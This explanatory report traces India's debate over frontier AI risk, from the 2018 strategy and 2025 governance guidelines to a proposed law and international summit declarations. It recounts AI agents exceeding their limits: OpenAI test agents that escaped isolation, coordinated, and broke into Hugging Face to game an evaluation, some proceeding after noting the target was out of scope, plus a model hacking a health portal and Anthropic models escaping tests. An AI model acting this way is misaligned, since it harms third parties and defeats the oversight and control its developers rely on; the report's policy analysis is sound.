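# The debate over frontier AI risk in India

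## What frontier AI risk is and why India began to argue about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mainly in the United States and China. The two that come up most in the Indian debate are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Frontier AI risk is the danger of large-scale harm from such models. The most extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

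India uses these models on a very large scale but builds none of them. Until recently, its public discussion of AI was mostly about data centres, start-ups and models for Indian languages. In September 2026, after a series of warnings from people inside the American companies, Indian technologists, officials and columnists began to argue over whether that discussion should also cover catastrophic risk.

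### The kinds of risk

Most Indians still think of AI as a chatbot, as the columnist Patralekha Chatterjee wrote in the Free Press Journal. A chatbot answers the questions a person types, while an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools with little human intervention. A chatbot's mistake does damage only if someone acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting the wrong file or making a mistaken payment.

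Misuse is the easiest kind of frontier risk to picture, because a person intends the harm. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published 38 case studies of people trying to abuse its models. Inder Gopal, a research professor at the Indian Institute of Science, singled out one in which a user asked for help making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the user took them to a competitor.

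Loss of control means any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In September, CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* reported a small example, in which an experimental OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health data portal during internal training, going beyond its assigned task. The fear is that a system could overstep in the same way and its operators would be unable to stop it.

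Concentration of power would be a danger even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz described as millions of systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed. If one company or government alone controlled those systems, its rivals, courts and voters would have little leverage over it.

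Present harms are those AI already causes, including deepfakes, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Job losses are a major concern in India. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research told CNA that campus hiring in the technology industry has become smaller and more selective as AI takes over the testing and basic coding that graduates used to start on. Present harms and frontier risks overlap. When the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called AI a double-edged sword, she listed cyberattacks, fraud, manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections, all of which happen today and could get worse with stronger models. Frontier risks are larger in scale, and because the catastrophes in question have not happened, the evidence for them has to come from tests, near misses and argument rather than from victims' testimony.

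### India's place in AI

India has more ChatGPT users than any other country, OpenAI's managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, said in November 2026. He added that the Indian user base had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). NDTV Profit's *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also told an Indian podcaster that India was the largest market. Neither executive gave a total. Few Indian firms pay for AI tools, however. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reported that 3.5% do, compared with 23.1% of firms in the United States. Private investment in Indian AI more than tripled in a year but was still only $4.1 billion in 2025.

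The government has tried to make up for scarce computing power with a shared pool of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, through its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. In February 2026 the pool held more than 38,000 chips, which researchers and start-ups could rent at ₹65 an hour, according to a government paper from the Press Information Bureau (PIB). By June it held more than 45,000, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. By August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 45,000 chips running day and night would supply those hours in under nine days. India's installed data-centre capacity is about 1,575 megawatts, according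 to government figures in EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026), and the rating agency Crisil expects it to grow fivefold by March 2030. The high-end chips come from abroad, as the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, acknowledged to the lower house of Parliament in August.

India has models of its own. The government has chosen 20 proposals for support, 12 of them for large models and eight for small ones. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, has built a model with 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and a rough measure of its size. In November the ministry unveiled three more: EKA-1, with 26 billion parameters, and two much smaller scientific models from the start-up ZenteiQ. Sarvam is now working towards a trillion parameters. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said in NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam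 AI* that a frontier model "will come in due course", but he gave no date.

Parameter counts are a poor measure of the remaining gap, since the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. Sarvam's business is a better clue. *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reported that in November the company announced a platform that sells access to other developers' models, including China's DeepSeek and Kimi and Google's Gemma. Krishnan defended the plan by saying that AI companies need revenue. Indian officials like to cite a Stanford index that ranks the country third in the world for AI "vibrancy". The index covers competitiveness and the health of the wider AI ecosystem, so a country can rank high without having a frontier model.

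India's AI policy starts at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), under the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years, according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*. About 44% of that money goes to computing capacity and 19% to Indian foundation models. MeitY can issue guidance by itself, and in November 2025 it released the voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines. For a binding AI law, the Cabinet must clear a bill and Parliament must pass it. India had no such law when the argument began in September 2026.

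### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its systems without any human telling them to.

On 26 August, OpenAI described the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had been testing how well several models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the activity came from a research model that it never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another. They bypassed both restrictions, began to share discoveries and divide up work, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and announced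 this the next day in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026).

As far as OpenAI could reconstruct, the agents were trying to pass the test. The models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that unsolved group. When they got stuck, they looked for answers in places they were not supposed to go. Many already had what they needed to score but carried on because they had misunderstood how the marking worked, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the target was probably outside their task and went ahead anyway, which makes the incident more than a simple malfunction, though still far from machines plotting against people.

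The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. It nevertheless called the episode a "warning shot", partly because of its own conduct. One internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed signals from the company's technical report.

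Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them for it and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their report gives an independent view of the attack itself, but the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the signs missed in May and June and of the agents' later intrusion into the company's network.

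Anthropic had a similar but milder problem. PBS reported that the two companies announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. In Anthropic's case, a setup error had left supposedly sealed tests open to the internet. The policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee wrote in the Hindustan Times that Anthropic found the three break-ins only after searching 141,006 test runs.

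### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the early training of models. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, rather than fake.

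Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, but Coxon's stood out for its reach, with more than 100 million views. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer stood to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, because he had left two months before his shares in the company would have become his. That removes one suspicion about his motives, but his post is still testimony about what his colleagues believe rather than a measurement of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, backed his account, replying that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Bhattacharjee reported that Hubinger puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity this decade above one in ten.

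Four days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He described a personal worry that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

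Amodei ruled out a halt. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough access to confirm it. He also explained why he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave, so researchers could put an extra year or two to use. His plan has three steps:

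- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify it.

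Altman replied within hours. He agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Both endorsements were limited. Altman adopted only one of the three steps, and Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. President Trump rejected the whole idea within days.

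### How the argument reached India

The news did not always arrive intact. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the July incident as the misbehaviour of an agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. There was no joint project; Hugging Face was the victim. (The title of OpenAI's first notice, with its talk of partnering, may have helped the mistake along.)

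Indian writers soon began to discuss what the story meant for India. Gopal observed that Amodei's essay does not mention the interests of India or the Global South, and called India a passive spectator, exposed to risks that others had assessed without its consent. The lawyer Prashant Mali told Chatterjee that a country which builds no frontier model can still become the victim of one. On 21 September the Press Trust of India quoted MeitY sources who saw "no reason" for the country to pause its AI research, because India is not at the frontier. The ministry's position changed considerably over the following weeks.

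People in this debate often conflate whether the risk is real with whether India should give it public attention. Bhattacharjee moves almost directly from one to the other, arguing that India should push for binding international rules because the builders admit that they may not be able to control their technology. The MeitY sources answered only a question about India's own research, which leaves open whether the danger exists. Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, noted that the government had not dismissed the safety concerns.

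Whether frontier AI risk is real and whether it deserves India's attention are separate questions. The first depends on what the models can do and how they behave under test. The second also depends on how far the harm could reach India, what Indian institutions could do about it, and what they would have to neglect in the meantime. Someone may accept every word of Amodei's warning and still hold that Indian ministers, with no frontier laboratory to regulate, should give their time to jobs and fraud. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the fears are overblown and likens the rogue agents to talented but unsupervised children. A reader who agrees with him may still want India to test foreign agents before they get near its payment systems.

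## How the government and Parliament moved from no AI law to a proposed one

For years the Indian government held that it did not need a dedicated AI law. It expected AI to speed up development, thought existing laws covered most of the harms, and worried that early rules would hold Indian firms back. In October 2026 the IT minister announced that it was time for a law. Officials had written about loss of control well before that, so the change was mainly in how the government wanted to respond to the danger.

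### From the 2018 strategy to the 2024 advisory

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published India's first national AI strategy in June 2018. The paper presented AI as a tool for development and chose five fields in which the state should promote it: healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. Its chapter on ethics covered biased decisions, systems that nobody can explain, and privacy. None of its recommendations addressed catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising in a paper written more than four years before ChatGPT.

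In April 2023 the IT ministry told Parliament in writing that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI, a reply that Hindustan Times recalled when the policy changed. ChatGPT was already widely used, and more than a thousand researchers and executives had just signed an open letter asking the leading laboratories to pause for six months. The ministry saw AI as a strategic sector that the state should help to grow. It acknowledged the risks of bias, privacy violations, opaque systems and unclear responsibility for harm, but did not mention the risk of humans losing control of AI.

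The government came closest to controlling the release of models with an advisory on 1 March 2024. Google's chatbot Gemini had recently answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, had complained that the answer broke Indian rules. MeitY then told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders were alarmed that they might need permission to release a product, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty. Chandrasekhar said the advisory applied only to large platforms. On 15 March MeitY replaced it, dropping the permission requirement and instead asking for labels warning users that the output might be wrong.

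The ministry was worried about false, biased or unlawful answers with a general election weeks away, not about dangerous capabilities. It learned from the episode that industry would fight prior approval and that its own legal power to demand approval was doubtful. Both problems came back in 2026.

### The Guidelines of November 2025

The next attempt took longer. An advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief scientist, had begun work on the subject in 2023, and its subcommittee's draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to review the submissions. MeitY published the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November.

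The committee started from seven principles, or sutras, which it adapted from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank:

- Trust is the foundation. People will not adopt AI at scale unless they trust the technology, its makers and its supervisors.
- People first. Humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over restraint. All other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
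- Fairness and equity. Developers should test their systems to make sure that they do not discriminate, particularly against marginalised communities.
- Accountability. Responsibility depends on what each party does, how great the risk is and how much care the party took.
- Understandable by design. Users and regulators should get clear explanations, so far as that is technically feasible.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability. Systems should withstand shocks, detect anomalies, give early warning of harm and use resources sparingly.

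The third sutra favours innovation less strongly than its title suggests. It puts innovation first only when all else is equal, which would not be the case if there were a serious danger. The committee did not explain how a regulator should weigh innovation against such a danger.

It then sorted the risks of AI into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security threats. It used "systemic risks" to mean disruptions to the AI supply chain from market concentration, political instability or changes in regulation, whereas the EU uses the term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The national security category covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, disinformation campaigns and autonomous weapons.

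The committee observed that AI agents were becoming able to direct themselves and collaborate, and that this might force a rethink of governance. It warned that advanced systems could create "covert protocols" or work together in ways that worsen security problems and cause "disruptive loss of control". Eight months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an incident that involved much this kind of coordination.

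The committee's remedies were more ordinary. It wanted people to review AI outputs at critical decision points and be able to override them. Where a system runs too fast for human review, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. It also wanted regular testing, monitoring, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors. These duties are sensible for a bank or a power company that uses AI, but they would have done little about the July incident, because the agents came out of their developer's own test and no Indian operator was involved.

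MeitY's committee did not want a separate AI law, mainly because India already had laws that could deal with many of the harms. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover deepfakes that impersonate people, and the data protection act covers training a model on personal data without consent. Where the committee found gaps, as in medical imaging, it preferred to amend the relevant law. India bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus because families have used them to abort girls, and the committee wanted the government to check whether AI that reads scans could be used to get around the ban.

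The Information Technology Act, which Parliament passed in 2000, gives "intermediaries" immunity for what their users post, provided they do not modify it. Intermediaries are companies that carry other people's content, including telecom operators, search engines and cyber cafes. A chatbot generates its own text, so the committee thought the immunity would probably not apply to many AI systems. It asked for an amendment to settle who is liable for what.

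The committee also had economic reasons. It described growth, inclusion and competitiveness as the primary goal at this stage, and it advised regulators not to require licences or approvals unless they considered them necessary. It hoped firms would follow voluntary standards in return for certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under controlled conditions with some legal protection. Its brief probably influenced its conclusion too, since MeitY had asked it to draw on existing laws, according to PIB.

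The committee left open the possibility of a later law. It wrote that a separate law was unnecessary "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". It expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured, and its action plan listed new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" among the long-term steps. By this reasoning, a worse assessment of the risks would justify a law sooner.

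It is unclear how the assessment could ever get worse. The committee wanted an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", drawing on a national database of AI incidents, and it told regulators to prioritize real and present harm or threats to life and livelihood. This approach works for fraud and deepfakes, whose victims can report them, but a catastrophe that has not happened produces no Indian incident reports. The committee also recommended scenario planning and research on future risks, which would help, but it did not explain how much weight forecasts should have relative to recorded harm.

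The Guidelines proposed a small AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate the ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the India AI Safety Institute would test systems and study risks. Mint's *AI governance* (2026), an opinion article on the first year of the Guidelines, reports that MeitY set up the expert committee and the coordinating group in April 2026, naming the latter the AI Governance and Economic Group. In February 2026 the ministry had amended its rules for online platforms to deal with deepfakes and other synthetic content. In June the RBI published draft guidelines on the risks of models used in finance. The government had therefore begun to carry out the Guidelines when the argument over frontier risk started, but most of what it had finished concerned deepfakes and particular industries.

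MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, defended the approach in December 2025. Hindustan Times later wrote that he had said that month that no dedicated AI law was being planned, but he sounded more flexible at an event in Washington on 8 December. In the transcript, CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), he argued that existing law could deal with deepfakes and privacy, and that legislation in some other areas would be premature. India would watch how such laws worked elsewhere and regulate "if need be", but it would not "rush headlong" into tight rules. He was also encouraged that social media companies had, in his experience, often complied voluntarily. He described MeitY, which is now drafting the rules, as primarily a promoter of the AI sector.

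### Parliament's small part

Parliament has mostly followed the government on AI. In a September 2025 report on fake news, its standing committee on communications and information technology asked the government to look into licensing people who create AI content and requiring labels on AI-generated videos. This went further than MeitY wanted, but the committee was addressing misinformation.

The only attempt at a general AI law came from Bharti Pardhi, a backbencher in the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), who introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, in December 2025. She proposed a national ethics committee, limits on AI surveillance, checks for bias and fines of up to ₹5 crore (50 million rupees). Her concerns were discrimination, surveillance and opaque decisions, which put the bill much closer to the 2018 strategy than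 to the warnings of 2026. The bill had little chance of passing. MPs who are not ministers often introduce bills to draw attention to a subject, and Parliament has not passed one of these private members' bills since 1970.

In 2026 ministers faced questions about AI. At the end of July, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Lok Sabha that the government was aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, according to webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). About a week earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. An "AI-enabled threat" usually means a criminal or a hostile state using AI, rather than a model attacking someone on its own.

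Both Houses then adjourned on 13 August and did not meet again until 30 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliament’s shortest winter session since 2014 draws criticism from Opposition leaders* (2026). Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and every ministerial statement described below came between those dates. MPs could comment outside Parliament, but they could not question a minister on the floor or force a debate.

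The four-day sitting that began on 30 November was devoted to a constitutional amendment connected with delimitation, the redrawing of parliamentary constituencies, which both Houses passed. The opposition politician K. C. Venugopal complained that the government had called the sitting solely for that purpose, according to Asianet Newsable's *Venugopal Attacks Modi Govt Over Short Winter Session of Parliament* (2026). The winter session proper was due to run from 21 to 30 December, with seven working days by his count, which left very little time for AI.

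### What the ministers said

Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman discussed the warnings at a financial technology conference in Mumbai on 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned and a day before Amodei published his essay. She quoted Coxon's charge that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives" and asked whether to examine it closely or assume that he was exaggerating. She said the resignation carried weight because senior people in the industry had acknowledged the substance of his concerns, according to The Tribune's *FM Sithramran says AI researcher’s resignation raises questions over AI safety safeguards* (2026).

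The finance minister's main argument was that "the question of AI going rogue" falls to society at large if safeguards do not arrive quickly and keep up with the technology. She called this "an unsustainable distribution of risk" (Panda, 2026, *FM calls for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid technology evolution*) and asked who in the global industry would show the public that safeguards were keeping pace.

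Sitharaman also claimed that one model, which she would not name, could sway public opinion without people noticing. She added that, as a politician, she could clearly see it influencing elections. The Indian Express' *AI a double edge sword, capable of even influencing electoral outcomes* reported the claim. She offered no evidence for it beyond her own judgement.

Her proposals were milder than her language. She asked for human oversight, circuit breakers and closer scrutiny of high-risk uses, all of which were already in the Guidelines, and for clearer responsibilities among regulators. She favoured lighter regulation of financial technology firms and welcomed the RBI's recognition of a new self-regulatory body for the industry. She also warned that institutions which stuck to old systems could lose ground or disappear. She would probably have agreed both that the frontier companies were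 dangerous and that Indian finance should adopt AI faster.

Ten days later, MeitY sources said India had no reason to pause its research. Taken literally, this did not contradict Sitharaman, who had not asked for a pause, but it also gave no sign of a new law.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the consultation paper on 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists the themes he gave for the draft regulations: safety and security, a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and restricting harm. Deepfakes would be a major focus. He called them a "nuisance" that could cause huge problems in society, according to *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

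Vaishnaw cautioned on that occasion that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" and said India would take a "techno-legal" approach. The term, which is used constantly in Indian AI policy, means building a legal requirement into the technology itself so that the system enforces it automatically. For example, a data-sharing system can release personal information only when it receives a digital token showing the person's consent. The 2025 committee thought such methods useful for protecting privacy, tracing AI-generated content and making automated decisions more transparent. These methods depend on the system staying within the limits its designers set. OpenAI's agents had got past theirs in July, so a techno-legal rule for frontier models would need stronger controls than the committee's examples.

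In the same announcement, Vaishnaw promoted AI as well as promising to regulate it. The government would guarantee the use of GPUs for up to five years and had floated proposals for another 10,000 of them.

On 23 October he went further, telling a conference in Delhi held by the broadcaster NDTV that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" and that India now needed a law, Hindustan Times reported. He argued that people must keep control over AI agents and models, their processes and the outcomes, and that they need a way to halt systems that "go out of control". These are concerns about frontier risk, though he did not use the term. He compared the task to nuclear energy, where countries agreed on principles together, and insisted that any Indian initiative had to be globally aligned.

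He kept the old priorities, saying that the government had always leaned towards innovation and criticising what he described as the European habit of swatting new ideas early. He gave no date for a bill and no details of its scope, the regulator or the penalties. He also did not say who would have the power to stop a system, or how they would stop a model running on servers in another country.

Reporters disagreed about how much he had committed to. Hindustan Times called the remarks a visible shift and expected a statute. NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out that he had announced no draft law and had not said whether the process would end in a standalone act, amendments or something else. Both readings are fair, because he said plainly that India should have a law, which his ministry had denied less than a year earlier, but said almost nothing about what would be in it.

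### The consultation paper

The consultation paper was due by 7 November, thirty days from 8 October, but by 23 October the promise had become "in coming weeks". In early November the ministry was still drafting it, according to officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*. In mid-November NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that it was expected "as early as next month". In late November officials told NDTV that the paper was being vetted internally and would go to other ministries before being released to the public. By 4 December there was still no sign that it had been published.

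Only unnamed officials have described what the proposed law may contain on frontier models. The most detailed account is NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*, in which officials described a separate safety framework for the most powerful models. Under it, a developer might have to show that it had adequate safeguards before releasing a model. The officials mentioned "a vetting process before it rolls out" and tests in a sandbox. A developer might also have to restrict certain functions or users. Possible rules for AI agents include human approval of sensitive actions, limits on access to critical systems, incident reporting and a way to stop an agent that behaves unsafely.

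A rule like this needs a definition of a frontier model. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to state, and it would exempt most Indian start-ups, since few of them could afford to cross it. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the officials thought that tests of capability might be needed as well. Such tests are harder to write into law and require people who can carry them out. The officials also worried that too broad a definition would burden university researchers and small firms.

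Pre-release vetting would in effect revive the demand for permission that MeitY made in March 2024 and withdrew two weeks later. It would apply only to a few very capable models, whereas the 2024 demand covered anything "under-tested". It would also rest on an act of Parliament. One official explained that the United States had used executive powers in the absence of legislation and that "the Indian system does not allow that". In the American case, the government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 on national security grounds and later lifted the restriction.

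Later reports described a different approach. In NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, from late November, officials said the government wanted to use existing laws where it could and avoid an entirely new regulatory structure. They discussed support for AI development, gaps in current laws, liability for harm and standards for testing. Testing standards could still cover frontier models, but the report did not mention the separate regime for them. Another official, speaking to Hindustan Times, preferred to let the regulators of banking, securities and other critical sectors set tighter rules, because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

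The officials may have disagreed, or each may have described a different part of a long paper. It is also unclear how far the work has progressed. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's sources said a draft law was in its final stages, but the officials who spoke to NDTV about a week later said drafting would follow the consultation.

The first account included a possible bill in the Budget Session, which normally opens at the end of January, but that looks optimistic. The same sources expected a 60-day public consultation, which would have run until the end of January even if it had begun on the last day of November. MeitY would then have to read the replies, settle the text and take it to the Cabinet. Indian governments can legislate quickly when they want to, but the government would have to treat this bill as urgent.

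People outside the government disagree about whether the delay matters. The Supreme Court lawyer N. S. Nappinai told NDTV that India tended to regulate technology cautiously and therefore late, and that it needed a robust AI law soon. She accepted the rules for online platforms as a stopgap but wanted obligations on anyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the think tank The Dialogue, was content to wait. He said regulators were already responding to the risks they saw, and gave the example of the securities regulator, which now requires investment advisers to tell clients how far they rely on AI. This example supports his point for present harms, but no Indian regulator has a comparable relationship with the companies that train frontier models.

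### Why the government changed its mind

Vaishnaw did not say which risks had crossed the threshold or how he had measured them, so any explanation is partly inference.

The summer's incidents, and the warnings that followed them, are the obvious explanation for the government's shift towards a law. Sitharaman cited Coxon's warning directly. Vaishnaw's demand for a way to stop systems that "go out of control" is consistent with the incidents, and NDTV presented them as the background to the proposed law. But he names none of them in the published reports of his speech, and sources in his ministry had seemed unmoved in late September. It is reasonable to guess from the timing and his wording that the incidents persuaded him.

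There is more direct evidence that deepfakes and other present harms prompted the proposed law. On 8 October Vaishnaw named deepfakes as a main target, and IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) listed them with AI safety as the paper's key focus. Officials later added financial fraud and psychological harm. But deepfakes had been the government's favourite example of a problem that existing law could solve, used by both the 2025 committee and Krishnan in Washington. If deepfakes were the whole reason for a new law, the government must have decided within a year that existing law could not solve the problem. That is possible, but nobody has said that the government changed its view.

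The officials' remark about executive powers gives a third reason, that India needs a statute before it can hold back a dangerous model. The retreat of March 2024 suggests that they are right. This explains why the government would choose a law over another advisory, but not why it began to want that power in October. The American restrictions in June may have given officials the idea, since they were an example of a government intervening over a model's capabilities, but that link is also an inference.

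Vaishnaw presented the change as largely consistent with earlier policy. He described two schools of thought, one of which lets a technology develop sufficiently before regulating it, and said that banks, insurers and manufacturers now had a good understanding of what AI could do and what harm it could cause. On this account, the government waited until it knew enough, as it had always said it would. A minister has an obvious interest in presenting a reversal this way. Still, the Guidelines did leave room for new laws, although they treated them as a long-term option and the government moved towards one within a year.

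The change probably had two causes. Deepfakes and fraud had already created a demand for rules, and the summer's incidents made it harder to argue that amendments and voluntary standards would be enough. The published paper should help show how much the incidents mattered. A law aimed at deepfakes and fraud would not need to define a frontier model or require tests before its release. If those provisions survive the vetting, the warnings from the American laboratories probably had a real effect on Indian policy.

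## What India has said at international AI summits

In November 2023, India signed an international declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause "catastrophic" harm. It did so at Bletchley Park in England, at the first of four government summits on AI, almost three years before Vaishnaw announced that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold. India took part in the second summit, in Seoul, and co-chaired the third, in Paris. It hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, and the declaration from that summit does not contain the word "risk".

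### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit with the European Union and agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that frontier models could do substantial harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and gives the developers of unusually powerful systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

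Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, represented India. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) reports that he told the plenary that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on the internet and had ended up with toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation". He did not want to repeat this with AI, and he wanted a coalition of nations to shape the rules, rather than one or two countries. His view of innovation was more cautious than that of the 2025 Guidelines.

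But his warning was mostly about present harms. His example was social media, and he repeatedly used the phrase "user harm". He was also due to join a session on the misuse of frontier models, including its implications for biosecurity, and on the second day he discussed how countries could reach a shared understanding of frontier risks. The government's AI portal, IndiaAI (2023), described the declaration to Indian readers as being about aligning AI with human intentions and exploring its full potential, and left out its mention of catastrophic harm.

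In May 2024 India signed a more specific text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed on it. They described "severe risks" from models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. OpenAI's agents got round safeguards in July 2026. The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

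The ministers at the Seoul summit also agreed that governments should set up frameworks for managing the risks of developing, deploying and using frontier models available in their jurisdictions. But they promised to promote outside testing only for models developed in their own jurisdictions. India therefore took on some responsibility for how Indians use ChatGPT without gaining any way to inspect the model behind it.

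A smaller group, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, went further and backed joint work on the science of AI safety in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). India was not among them.

### Paris

France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and invited Prime Minister Modi to co-chair it. India and China signed the final statement, along with 56 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The words "frontier" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only AI risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Their priorities were access, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international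 cooperation. They did not mention the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then.

Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the meeting sidelined discussion of AI risks and that the United States and Britain did not sign.

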